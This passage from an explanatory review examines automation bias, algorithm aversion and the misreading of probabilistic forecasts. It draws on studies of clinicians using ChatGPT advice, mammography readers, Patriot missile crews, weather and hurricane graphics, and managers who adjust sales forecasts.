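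Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group chose the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the loss on the altered cases was probably larger than the average loss. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so the wrong advice did harm even though reading it was optional.

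In the trial, doctors with flawed advice did worse than doctors with good advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also can't show that fluent text misleads people more than a number or a red bar does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

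### When the AI marks nothing

Most of these experiments gave people a wrong answer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also studied what happens when the AI leaves something out. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined mammograms from 60 cases. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. In those cases, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers without the tool and 39% with it.

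The readers may have searched the images less thoroughly. Or they may have seen the same suspicious spot both times and worried about it less because the AI hadn't marked it. Eye tracking showed that, for the cancers the AI missed, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, a drop of about 6%, while detection fell by nearly half. A small average change could still hide a failure to look at the one spot that mattered, but the second explanation remains quite plausible. Fixations also became shorter, but reports of the study disagree about where. The conference abstract says this happened on the AI's false alarms, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* says it happened on the cancers the AI missed.

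With the AI, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, unexpectedly rose from 21% to 39%, even though the AI had marked something harmless in 14 cases without cancer. A reader who followed those false prompts would have recalled the women needlessly. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI, but only two did when it showed three false prompts.

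These readers made omission errors without a matching rise in commission errors. The researchers suggest that people may find it easier to dismiss a false prompt than to notice a missing one, which is plausible because a prompt shows the reader where to look. But all of them read the cases first without AI and then with it. If they had become less willing to recall patients by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, and the missing prompts would explain only part of the drop from 71% to 39%.

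### How far expertise protects people

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists of varying experience. Each rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
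|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

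Someone who copied every suggestion would score 100% in the middle column and zero in the last. Even the inexperienced radiologists departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were evidently forming some judgement of their own. In the earlier formula, experience raised the detection rate *d* from about 20% to 46% but hardly changed the wrong-override rate *o*, which was 20% for the least experienced group and 18% for the most. The experts were better at telling which advice was bad, rather than more likely to reject advice of every kind.

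The drop from the middle column to the last overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably helped on the other mammograms. To measure that harm alone, one would need to know how the same radiologists rated the 12 mammograms without any suggestion.

More recent studies of breast imaging also find that experience helps. When radiologists in Pesapane's study saw wrong advice before judging a case themselves, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, though each group had only two radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, with estimates generated by ChatGPT-4 Turbo. The residents chose the right management for the patient in 84.0% of readings when the estimate was correct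 and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Residents early in their training became much less accurate when the estimate was wrong, while the accuracy of advanced residents changed little.

Morey and colleagues are more sceptical, and say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Their own experiment is a weak test, because only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses, but other evidence supports the claim. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were professionals, and the doctors in the ChatGPT trial had studied how to evaluate a language model's output. Expertise probably helps most when it gives a person a firm answer of their own to compare with the machine's. A radiologist who has seen thousands of similar mammograms has such an answer, but even a very experienced pilot may not when facing a fire warning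 for the first time.

### Do planted errors exaggerate the harm?

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a working system. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, and Pesapane's team altered 30%. The ChatGPT trial gave one group errors in half the cases. In Taib's test set, the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. Planting many errors keeps an experiment short, but the results can't be used as rates of harm in practice. The researchers in Milan describe their study as a demonstration that the bias exists and can be reduced, not an estimate of how often it occurs in screening.

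The number of bad decisions depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In the Dratsch experiment, very experienced radiologists misrated 54.5% of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. At an AI error rate of 30%, they would miss about 164 errors per 1,000 mammograms. At 1%, they would miss five or six, and at most ten even if they trusted the AI completely.

Jabbour's results allow a similar calculation that includes the benefit of good advice. Let *b* be the share of predictions that are as misleading as those of the biased model, and suppose the rest help as much as the standard model did. Without explanations, the gains and losses cancel when

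2.9 × (1 − *b*) = 11.3 × *b*

which gives *b* = 0.20. Clinicians would therefore diagnose more accurately with the AI, on average, as long as fewer than about one prediction in five was that misleading. At one in a hundred, the net gain would be about 2.8 percentage points. People might well be less alert to errors that rare, but a prediction shown in 1% of cases can't lower overall accuracy by more than one point, so the gain would still be at least 1.9.

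However, an average gain can hide a serious loss for particular patients. A systematically biased model makes the same mistake whenever a certain feature appears. If 1% of patients have that feature, all the harm falls on them, and they would be better off with a doctor who had never seen the prediction.

Planted errors could also make people look better at catching mistakes than they are in practice. Participants who see a wrong answer every few cases have many chances to become suspicious, unlike users of a 99% accurate system. Researchers can also plant errors in cases that people find easy, while a real system may fail on cases that are hard for everyone. Taib's team used real errors from a commercial product. Without the AI's help, their readers still missed 29% of the cancers it had missed and wrongly flagged 79% of the healthy cases it had wrongly flagged. The intensive-care algorithm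 in Morey's experiment, however, failed on cases that nurses found easy, so we have no general rule for how closely human and machine errors will coincide.

People often do better with AI in studies that don't single out its errors. Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that overall detection accuracy was higher with AI, although average sensitivity and specificity did not clearly change. The radiologists also spent longer looking at areas that contained real lesions. Directing readers' attention helped here, but the same process narrows their search when the AI is wrong.

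Residents also improved in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), where ten of them read 112 mammography examinations alone and then with AI. Their sensitivity for suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, measured against expert judgement rather than biopsy results. They changed their rating in only 9.7% of readings, so they don't seem to have simply copied the AI.

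There is similar evidence for language models. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 American doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain and recorded their decisions before and after advice from GPT-4. Stein reports that the advice raised accuracy from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw one patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw another.

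In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane contrasts Taib's result with another study that *Radiology* published a week later, in July 2026. In that study, AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. He accepts both findings and attributes the difference to the human reader, but the choice of cases matters at least as much. Taib's sharp drop came from the 14 cancers the AI had missed, whereas an overall detection rate also includes the cancers it found, so the same tool and readers could produce both results.

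### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, in separate incidents, killing three people. In both cases the system had classified the aircraft as a threat, and the operators relied on that classification when they fired.

According to a later analysis of the shootings, summarised by Stein, the system's classification was wrong and the crews trusted it without adequate independent verification. The analysis called this trust misuse of the automation and considered it a primary contributing factor. It also found that training had put too little emphasis on checking how the system identified threats. It traced the underlying problem to the system's development, the training and the organisation's culture, and did not attribute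 the deaths to individual crew error alone.

The situation made commission errors likely even for well-trained crews. A missile-defence crew may have less than a minute to decide, and verifying a target independently takes mental effort that is hard to spare. If the classification is right, a delay could be fatal to the people the battery protects. Operators can hardly work out in that time how much contrary evidence should be enough to hold fire, so they need to learn this in training. Crews who have learned mainly to act on the classification will tend to act on it even when it is wrong.

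The case shows, as no simulator study can, how a wrong classification can pass through a human check and kill people. It doesn't provide a detection rate, because investigators examined these two engagements after they had ended in deaths. Estimating *d* would also require knowing how often Patriot crews received a false classification, checked it and held their fire.

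## Misreading what an accurate forecast says

An operator can also make a wrong decision by misunderstanding a correct prediction. Suppose a well-calibrated predictor gives the cooling-water pump a 30% chance of failing within two days, so about 30 of every 100 pumps with this forecast fail. An operator who thinks 30% describes how serious the fault is may leave the pump running when its loss would be very damaging. A better predictor wouldn't prevent this, because the number was already right. Much of the evidence on such errors comes from weather forecasts, which have given the American public numerical probabilities since 1965.

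### What the percentage refers to

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what the forecast in the title means. They could choose rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, that at least a trace of rain falls on about three in ten of the days that get this forecast. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a third to a fifth of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. Most of the Europeans preferred "30% of the time", and in all four European cities people picked the correct answer most often as the least appropriate. A few respondents thought the forecast meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

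Most people could correctly restate a 30% chance of rain as three in ten, but they disagreed about the reference class, the set of cases that the three in ten belong to. Someone who thinks of hours or districts also believes that it will certainly rain somewhere, which the forecast doesn't imply. People who had lived with such forecasts for a larger share of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (a correlation of 0.2). Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, cite a 2020 study in which most German respondents still thought the percentage referred to the time or the region.

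Misreading the forecast had little effect on when people would take an umbrella. On average, those who understood it would take one once the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage meant how long it would rain and 51% for those who thought it meant how much of the region would get rain. They may all have learned from experience when to carry an umbrella without knowing how meteorologists define the number.

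Misunderstanding the reference class may matter more when people have no such experience. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Patients seemed less anxious once he told them how many in ten would have a problem.

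Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class with every probability, although their survey didn't test whether this works. For the pump, the display could read, "Of 100 pumps with readings like these, about 30 fail within two days." It should also define failure, since a pump that exceeds its vibration limit may still move water.

### Ranges and hurricane cones

Joslyn and Savelli call it a deterministic construal error when someone reads a display of uncertainty as a definite quantity. They discovered this error by accident in the experiments for *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013). Participants saw a temperature forecast with a bracket marking the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a key explained the bracket, 36% of participants mistook its upper end for the day's high and its lower end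 for the night's low. As a result, some of them made poor decisions about whether to issue a heat or freeze warning.

The researchers tried broken lines, blurred edges and a key inside the graphic, but people made the error at about the same rate. When they replaced the picture with text, 94% of participants identified the forecast temperatures correctly. Weather websites often show daily highs and lows, so participants may have assumed they already knew what the picture meant and ignored the key.

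Professionals make similar mistakes. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study in which a third of the professional weather forecasters shown a map of the probability of rain took deeper colour to mean heavier rain. In another study, almost half of the expert users, from fields such as emergency management and energy, read a grey area as a forecast of normal temperatures when it showed only their probability.

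The best-known example is the "cone of uncertainty" on American hurricane maps, which shows where the centre of the storm may go. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* explains that forecasters draw a circle around each forecast position, large enough to have contained the storm's centre in 67% of their forecasts over the previous five years, and then join the circles. If errors stay similar, the centre will be outside any particular circle about one time in three. The cone widens with time because forecasts further ahead are less accurate, whether or not the storm grows.

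Evans, Broad and colleagues surveyed 2,847 Florida residents for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"* (2021). Only 18% correctly answered all five questions about what the hurricane forecast map shows. Of those surveyed, 44% thought the map showed the storm's size, 48% thought the cone meant that no damage was predicted outside it, and 48% thought the cone contained every possible path.

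These questions were true or false, however, so someone guessing would be wrong half the time. When respondents ranked the map's storm categories by how much they would worry, slightly more put the weakest first (29%) than the strongest (26%), which suggests that many were guessing or paying little attention. Experiments give firmer evidence of the error. Joslyn and Savelli report that people expect a larger storm and more damage from the cone than from the same forecast drawn as separate paths.

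Better forecasts could make these misreadings more harmful. The cone shrinks as forecast errors do, so someone who takes its width for the size of the storm will expect a smaller storm. More people will also live just outside the cone and think they are safe, although the storm's centre will still be outside a given circle a third of the time. In 2026 the Center is testing a cone based on 90% of past errors, which should make the edge less misleading.

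Adding information to the hurricane map has had limited success. Researchers at Florida State University tested a version with inland watches and warnings. *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* reports that it helped people find the areas under a watch but not those under a warning, and that it didn't change their sense of the risk or their plans.

### Why most warnings from a 99% accurate system can be false

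Suppose a predictor warns of a pump fault that affects one pump in 1,000. The predictor's sensitivity, the share of faulty pumps it warns about, is 99%. Its specificity, the share of healthy pumps for which it gives no warning, is also 99%. How likely is a warning to be true?

The easiest way to work this out is to count cases. In a million checks there are 1,000 faults, and the predictor warns about 990 of them. It also warns about 1% of the 999,000 healthy pumps, which adds 9,990 false warnings. Only 990 of the 10,980 warnings, or 9%, are true. In general:

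share of warnings that are true = (sensitivity × event rate) / [sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)]

The table keeps sensitivity and specificity at 99% and changes only how common the fault is.

| Event rate | Faults per million checks | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
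| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

An operator who knows only that the system is 99% accurate may think that each warning is 99% likely to be true. At an event rate of 1 in 1,000, only about one warning in eleven is true, so that estimate is eleven times too high. The operator has confused the chance of a warning given a fault with the chance of a fault given a warning. The 99% figure averages the many checks that give no warning, where the system is wrong only about once in 99,000, with the few that do, where it is usually wrong. A device that never gave a warning would be useless but still 99.9% accurate at this event rate.

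A warning that is 9% likely to be true is useful because a fault is 90 times as likely after the warning as before it. It is a better reason to take a second measurement than to shut down the pump. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, a pump that fails both has a 91% chance of being faulty. But if both tests depend on the same bad sensor, the second adds very little. Operators also need to know that false warnings are normal when faults are this rare, because frequent false alarms can make them distrust even a good system.

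Counts like those in the table are called natural frequencies. They show how rare the fault is, which percentages for sensitivity and specificity do not. An icon array shows this in a picture, with one small symbol for each case. Joslyn and Savelli cite evidence that icon arrays help people combine the accuracy of a medical test with how common the disease is, especially people who are less comfortable with numbers. The picture may not be essential, since another study they cite got similar results by adding information to a text version of the problem.

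### Predicted readings and remaining life

A control-room screen can show a pump's current readings alongside forecasts like those from the VIPER maintenance program. Suppose a bearing is at 70°C and the model predicts 90°C in six hours. An operator who glances at the graph and mistakes 90°C for the current temperature may stop the pump before a replacement is ready. If the bearing is too hot now but the model predicts that it will cool, the same mistake could leave an overheating pump running.

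The temperature-bracket experiments make it plausible that operators would confuse a predicted reading with a current one, because participants mistook an unfamiliar quantity for one they were used to seeing. But the experiments tested weather graphics rather than plant displays, so we can't infer from them how often trained operators would make this mistake. The forecasters who misread rain maps show only that training doesn't prevent every misreading. Display designers can reduce the risk by separating measured from predicted values and putting a time next to each prediction.

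Some maintenance software estimates a pump's remaining useful life, the time left before it fails. If the median estimate is 30 days, half of the pumps with that estimate will fail sooner. An operator who treats it as a guarantee and books the repair for day 30 will be too late half the time.

Assume, for illustration, that failure times follow a normal distribution around day 30 with a standard deviation of 8 days. To have a 95% chance of repairing the pump before it fails, the operator must act by about day 17:

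30 − 1.645 × 8 = 16.8 days

With a more accurate model that has a standard deviation of 2 days, the date moves to about day 27, which gives the operator ten more days of use for the same risk. But someone who waits until day 30 is still too late half the time, however accurate the model becomes. The display would be safer if it gave the date by which 5% of similar pumps have failed as well as the middle estimate. As with predicted temperatures, this reasoning applies general findings about uncertainty to maintenance, and direct tests with maintenance staff would be more convincing.

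### Accuracy in unfamiliar conditions

People may also assume that an average accuracy figure applies to every case. Suppose a plant spends 95% of its time at steady full power, when the predictor is right 99.5% of the time, and 5% starting up or shutting down, when it is right 80% of the time. The predictor's overall accuracy is 98.5%. An operator who relies on that figure during start-up expects about one error in 67 predictions but gets one in five.

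The average also doesn't show how little some conditions have been tested. In a test of 1,000 predictions from this plant, only 50 would come from start-up or shutdown, and none from a plant state that never occurred during the test.

In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) list poor performance on cases outside the training data among the known problems of AI systems in use. They argue that doctors need to know which diseases and groups of patients a system predicts well, not just its overall accuracy. They don't measure how often users apply an accuracy figure to cases it doesn't cover.

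Steyvers and Kumar also cite research showing that people can judge an AI's accuracy without feedback, by comparing its answers with their own in cases where they feel sure. This probably works less well in unfamiliar conditions, where operators are sure of fewer answers. The AI's stated confidence may not reveal its errors either. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work that found modern neural networks are often wrong even when their confidence is high.

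### Numbers, words and pictures

People can still use probabilities. Joslyn and Savelli report that numerical uncertainty generally leads people to trust forecasts more and make economically better decisions than a single predicted value does. In one study they describe, farmers in Zimbabwe with little or no formal mathematical education chose crops using a spinning wheel that showed the chances of a wet or dry year, and their decisions improved as they went along. In another, people shown the uncertainty in bus arrival times chose better times to be at the stop than people shown only one arrival time.

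The temperature brackets helped too, even though a large minority misread them. People given an 80% range made better decisions about freeze warnings than people given a single number. They also expected a narrower range of temperatures, so leaving out the uncertainty had made people imagine more of it. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found that ranges helped a wide group of users as well as students, and that the advantage didn't depend on education. People can evidently use a range well without being able to explain the statistics behind it.

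Words such as "likely" and "possible" are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them differently. According to Joslyn and Savelli, people have given "likely" values from 50% to 99%, and interpretations of "possible" cluster around 5% and 55%. An operator who is told that a pump failure is "possible" could reasonably ignore the message or start preparing a replacement.

Pictures help with some tasks. In a wildfire experiment, people under time pressure made better evacuation decisions with coloured maps than with text, but the format made little difference when they had time to think. *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* (2019) found that people estimated probabilities with the least bias from plots that drew many possible outcomes as separate lines. But in a study of shipping decisions, similar plots made the ice forecast look more uncertain than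 other formats with the same information, though people made much the same decisions.

In two tornado studies that Joslyn and Savelli review, people took more protective action with probability maps than with an ordinary warning area when the chance of a tornado was above about 50% or 60%, but there was little difference at lower probabilities. A nuclear operator may need to act on a 5% chance of a serious failure, so a display would probably have to give the recommended action as well as the probability.

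### How people read an AI's confidence

People can misread an AI's stated confidence in the same way they misread a chance of rain. For *When Should I Trust This*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels such as 85%. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

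Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer, with or without information about confidence or sources. This information slightly affected how people rated the chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. The study measured opinions after one answer, so it can't show how such information affects decisions over months of use.

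In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. The difference was small. Among people who saw no explanation, confidence averaged 5.88 on a seven-point scale when the AI was more certain and 5.68 when it was less certain. But the AI's certainty still affected confidence more than whether its advice was correct. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.12 for certainty and 0.03 for correctness.

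People don't always accept an AI's advice more readily when the AI is more confident. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that an AI's confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to its answer, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly rejected confident AI judgements that someone was lying. Low AI confidence seems to make people more careful, at least in medicine. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, found that low confidence reduced trust and agreement and made diagnosis take longer, while high confidence raised trust only slightly.

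That caution is useful only if low-confidence predictions are more likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. People became more sceptical of both good and bad advice.

Explanations can make people more confident without improving their judgment. In experiments with 301 people reported in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations from a language model increased confidence in its answers but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, in one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 while their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

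The stated number may itself be wrong. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a language model on questions where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number. Although numbers are clearer to readers than words, this model's numbers were much less reliable. A designer would therefore do better to calculate a displayed percentage from the model's past record than to ask the model for one.

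People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated AI if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common in a moving display. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly. When the AI was overconfident, they believed 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

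Li and Steyvers model this learning with two quantities. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that a person gives it, then

ln[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × ln[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between *v* and what actually happened. Before people had any experience with the AI, *b* averaged about 0.60 and *w* about 0.69. At those values, a person reads 90% confidence as about 89%, but 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. New users therefore trust the AI too much when it reports low confidence.

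Some participants saw an AI whose low-confidence answers were more likely to be right than its high-confidence ones. By the end, 44% of them had not learned to use its confidence scores, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People can adjust for scores that are too high or too low more easily than they can give up the idea that higher confidence means a better answer.

Learning would take much longer with a highly accurate predictor. Each person in this experiment saw about 25 errors in nine minutes, but a 99% accurate predictor would have to make about 2,500 predictions to produce as many.

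## Overriding predictions that are right

An operator can understand a correct forecast and still reject it. For example, a predictor forecasts that a cooling-water pump will fail within two days, the operator decides that the vibration is nothing unusual, and the pump fails. Such under-reliance does more harm as predictors improve, because more of the predictions that operators might reject are right. The team-error formula therefore multiplies the wrong-override rate *o* by *r*.

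### When the operator and the predictor disagree

Suppose the question is simply whether the pump will fail within two days. The predictor is right 95% of the time and an operator judging alone is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to be wrong when the predictor is. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

predictor right, operator wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

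predictor wrong, operator right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

The operator and the predictor disagree in 23% of cases, and the predictor is right in 0.19/0.23 of those, or about 83%. An operator who always accepts the predictor's answer is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for one who never does. Even an operator who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would be right 87.5% of the time.

The table keeps the operator at 80% and changes the predictor.

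| Predictor's accuracy | How often they disagree | Predictor right when they disagree | Accuracy lost by always overriding | Extra evidence needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 0 points | more than 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 10 points | 2.25 to 1 |
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 15 points | 4.75 to 1 |
| 99% | 21% | 96% | 19 points | 24.75 to 1 |

As the machine's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, disagreements become only a little less common. The operator's prediction still differs from the machine's in about one case in five, and the operator may not realise that nearly all of these disagreements now come from their own mistakes.

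The last column compares the two track records. At 95% accuracy, the predictor's record gives odds of 19 to 1 for its answer and the operator's gives 4 to 1 for the opposite answer, so together they favour the predictor's answer by 19/4, or 4.75 to 1. If the two possible mistakes are equally harmful, overriding is the better choice only when the operator has further evidence that is more than 4.75 times as likely if the operator is right as if the predictor is right. Neither the operator's answer nor the predictor's can already reflect that evidence. Looking at the same vibration readings again doesn't count, but a note in the log that a crew moved the vibration sensor that morning might, if the predictor doesn't have access to the log.

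The operator's 80% is also an average. If they are right 97% of the time when they feel certain, and the predictor is no better than usual in those cases, they should override it when they feel certain and defer to it otherwise. Steyvers and Kumar write that, in general, a less accurate person can improve on an AI as long as the gap in accuracy stays below a threshold, which depends on how much the person's errors overlap with the AI's.

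People and machines often make errors on the same ambiguous cases. If the operator and the 95%-accurate predictor were both wrong in 4% of cases, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent, the predictor would be right in 94% of their disagreements. If they were never wrong together, it would be right in 80%.

### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested its causes in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of the studies, people used application data to forecast how well business students had done on their course. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw how a statistical model's forecasts had turned out, how a person's had, both, or neither. They then chose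 whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the person's. In four of the studies, the person was the participant themselves.

People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task, so the model was the better choice on both. Yet participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. The 741 who saw both the model and a person perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one. People who were equally confident in both mostly chose the human.

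Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

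Someone who guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, is advised 160 and settles on 155 has given the advice a weight of 50%. On a task like this, people gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar for predicting the popularity of songs (37% and 21%) and romantic attraction (38% and 26%). On average, 119 academics asked to predict the attraction result expected people to favour the human advice.

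The two results are consistent because people turned against the model only after seeing it make errors. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues reran that condition of the airline task, 66% of people chose the model over themselves.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on which human is the alternative. In the same experiment, 88% chose the model over another participant, while 66% chose it over themselves. The preference for algorithms may be weaker when the alternative is a human expert. Paul Goodwin, who studies business forecasting, describes in The Conversation a study in Turkey where people could alter share-price forecasts. They made significantly bigger changes when they thought the forecasts came from a computer rather than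 a financial expert.

In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants trusted the algorithm more than another person, but they moved their own estimates only 34% of the way toward its advice, when the best policy was to adopt it outright.

Professional experience made this worse. Seventy people who worked in American national security gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than ordinary participants' forecasts. That comparison rests on just three questions, and on one of them the advice was a 12% chance for an event that did happen. Still, it suggests that the independence that helped the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment can also make people less accurate. The radiologists could check each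 suggestion against an image they knew how to read, but a forecaster asked about Brexit had no comparable check.

How strongly people would turn against a 99% accurate predictor is less clear. The student model missed by about 22 percentile points on average, so participants saw it err repeatedly. They also made only one decision about delegating and never learned how much it hurt their results, as Steyvers and Kumar point out. Steyvers and Kumar review later studies in which people could choose case by case. In one, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) found that people considered their own confidence, the AI's confidence and its overall accuracy, and came close to the best possible strategy. Li and Steyvers's experiment on miscalibrated confidence also suggests that aversion can fade with feedback, though many operators get far less feedback than the participants did.

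### Managers who change sales forecasts

Companies that plan their stock by computer record the computer's forecast, the manager's revision and the eventual sales, so their records can be used to test whether overrides improve accuracy. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, the managers' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

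An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives a fuller breakdown. The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in the other. The table shows average errors as a percentage of actual sales.

| Company and change | Computer's error | Error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
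|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |

Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast, since a forecast can be too high by any amount but never more than 100% too low. For the manufacturers' upward changes, the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so the typical change helped a little, and some large overshoots raised the average. At the retailer, upward changes raised both the median and the average error. About half of them went in the wrong direction, a share that doesn't depend on how error is measured.

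A large change to a forecast usually has a definite reason, such as a promotion the computer doesn't know about. Small changes are more often reactions to noise. A sales forecast deliberately leaves out random variation, so it almost never matches actual sales exactly. Goodwin argues that managers take these gaps as signs of incompetence, see patterns in them that aren't there, and invent explanations for the patterns. He contrasts this with satellite navigation, which is usually right and so makes drivers inattentive. If he is correct, the form of the prediction affects which error people make. An operator may rely too much on predictions of whether a pump will fail and too little on forecasts of its bearing temperature to the nearest degree, even if the two are equally good.

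Telling people that their changes make forecasts worse may not stop them. Goodwin describes an Australian experiment in which participants kept relying on their own judgement even when they saw on screen that they were 18.1% less accurate than the computer. He also suspects that some managers change forecasts to please the boss or justify their job. In an older survey that the working paper cites, 92% of forecasters at a multinational thought office politics influenced their forecasts.

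These companies' software was far from 99% accurate. At the retailer, assuming that sales would stay the same was more accurate than either the computer's forecasts or the managers'. A person with fresh information can easily improve on a forecast that poor. If the forecasts were better, the same habits would do more harm, because fewer of the changes would correct a real error.

### False alarms and missed warnings

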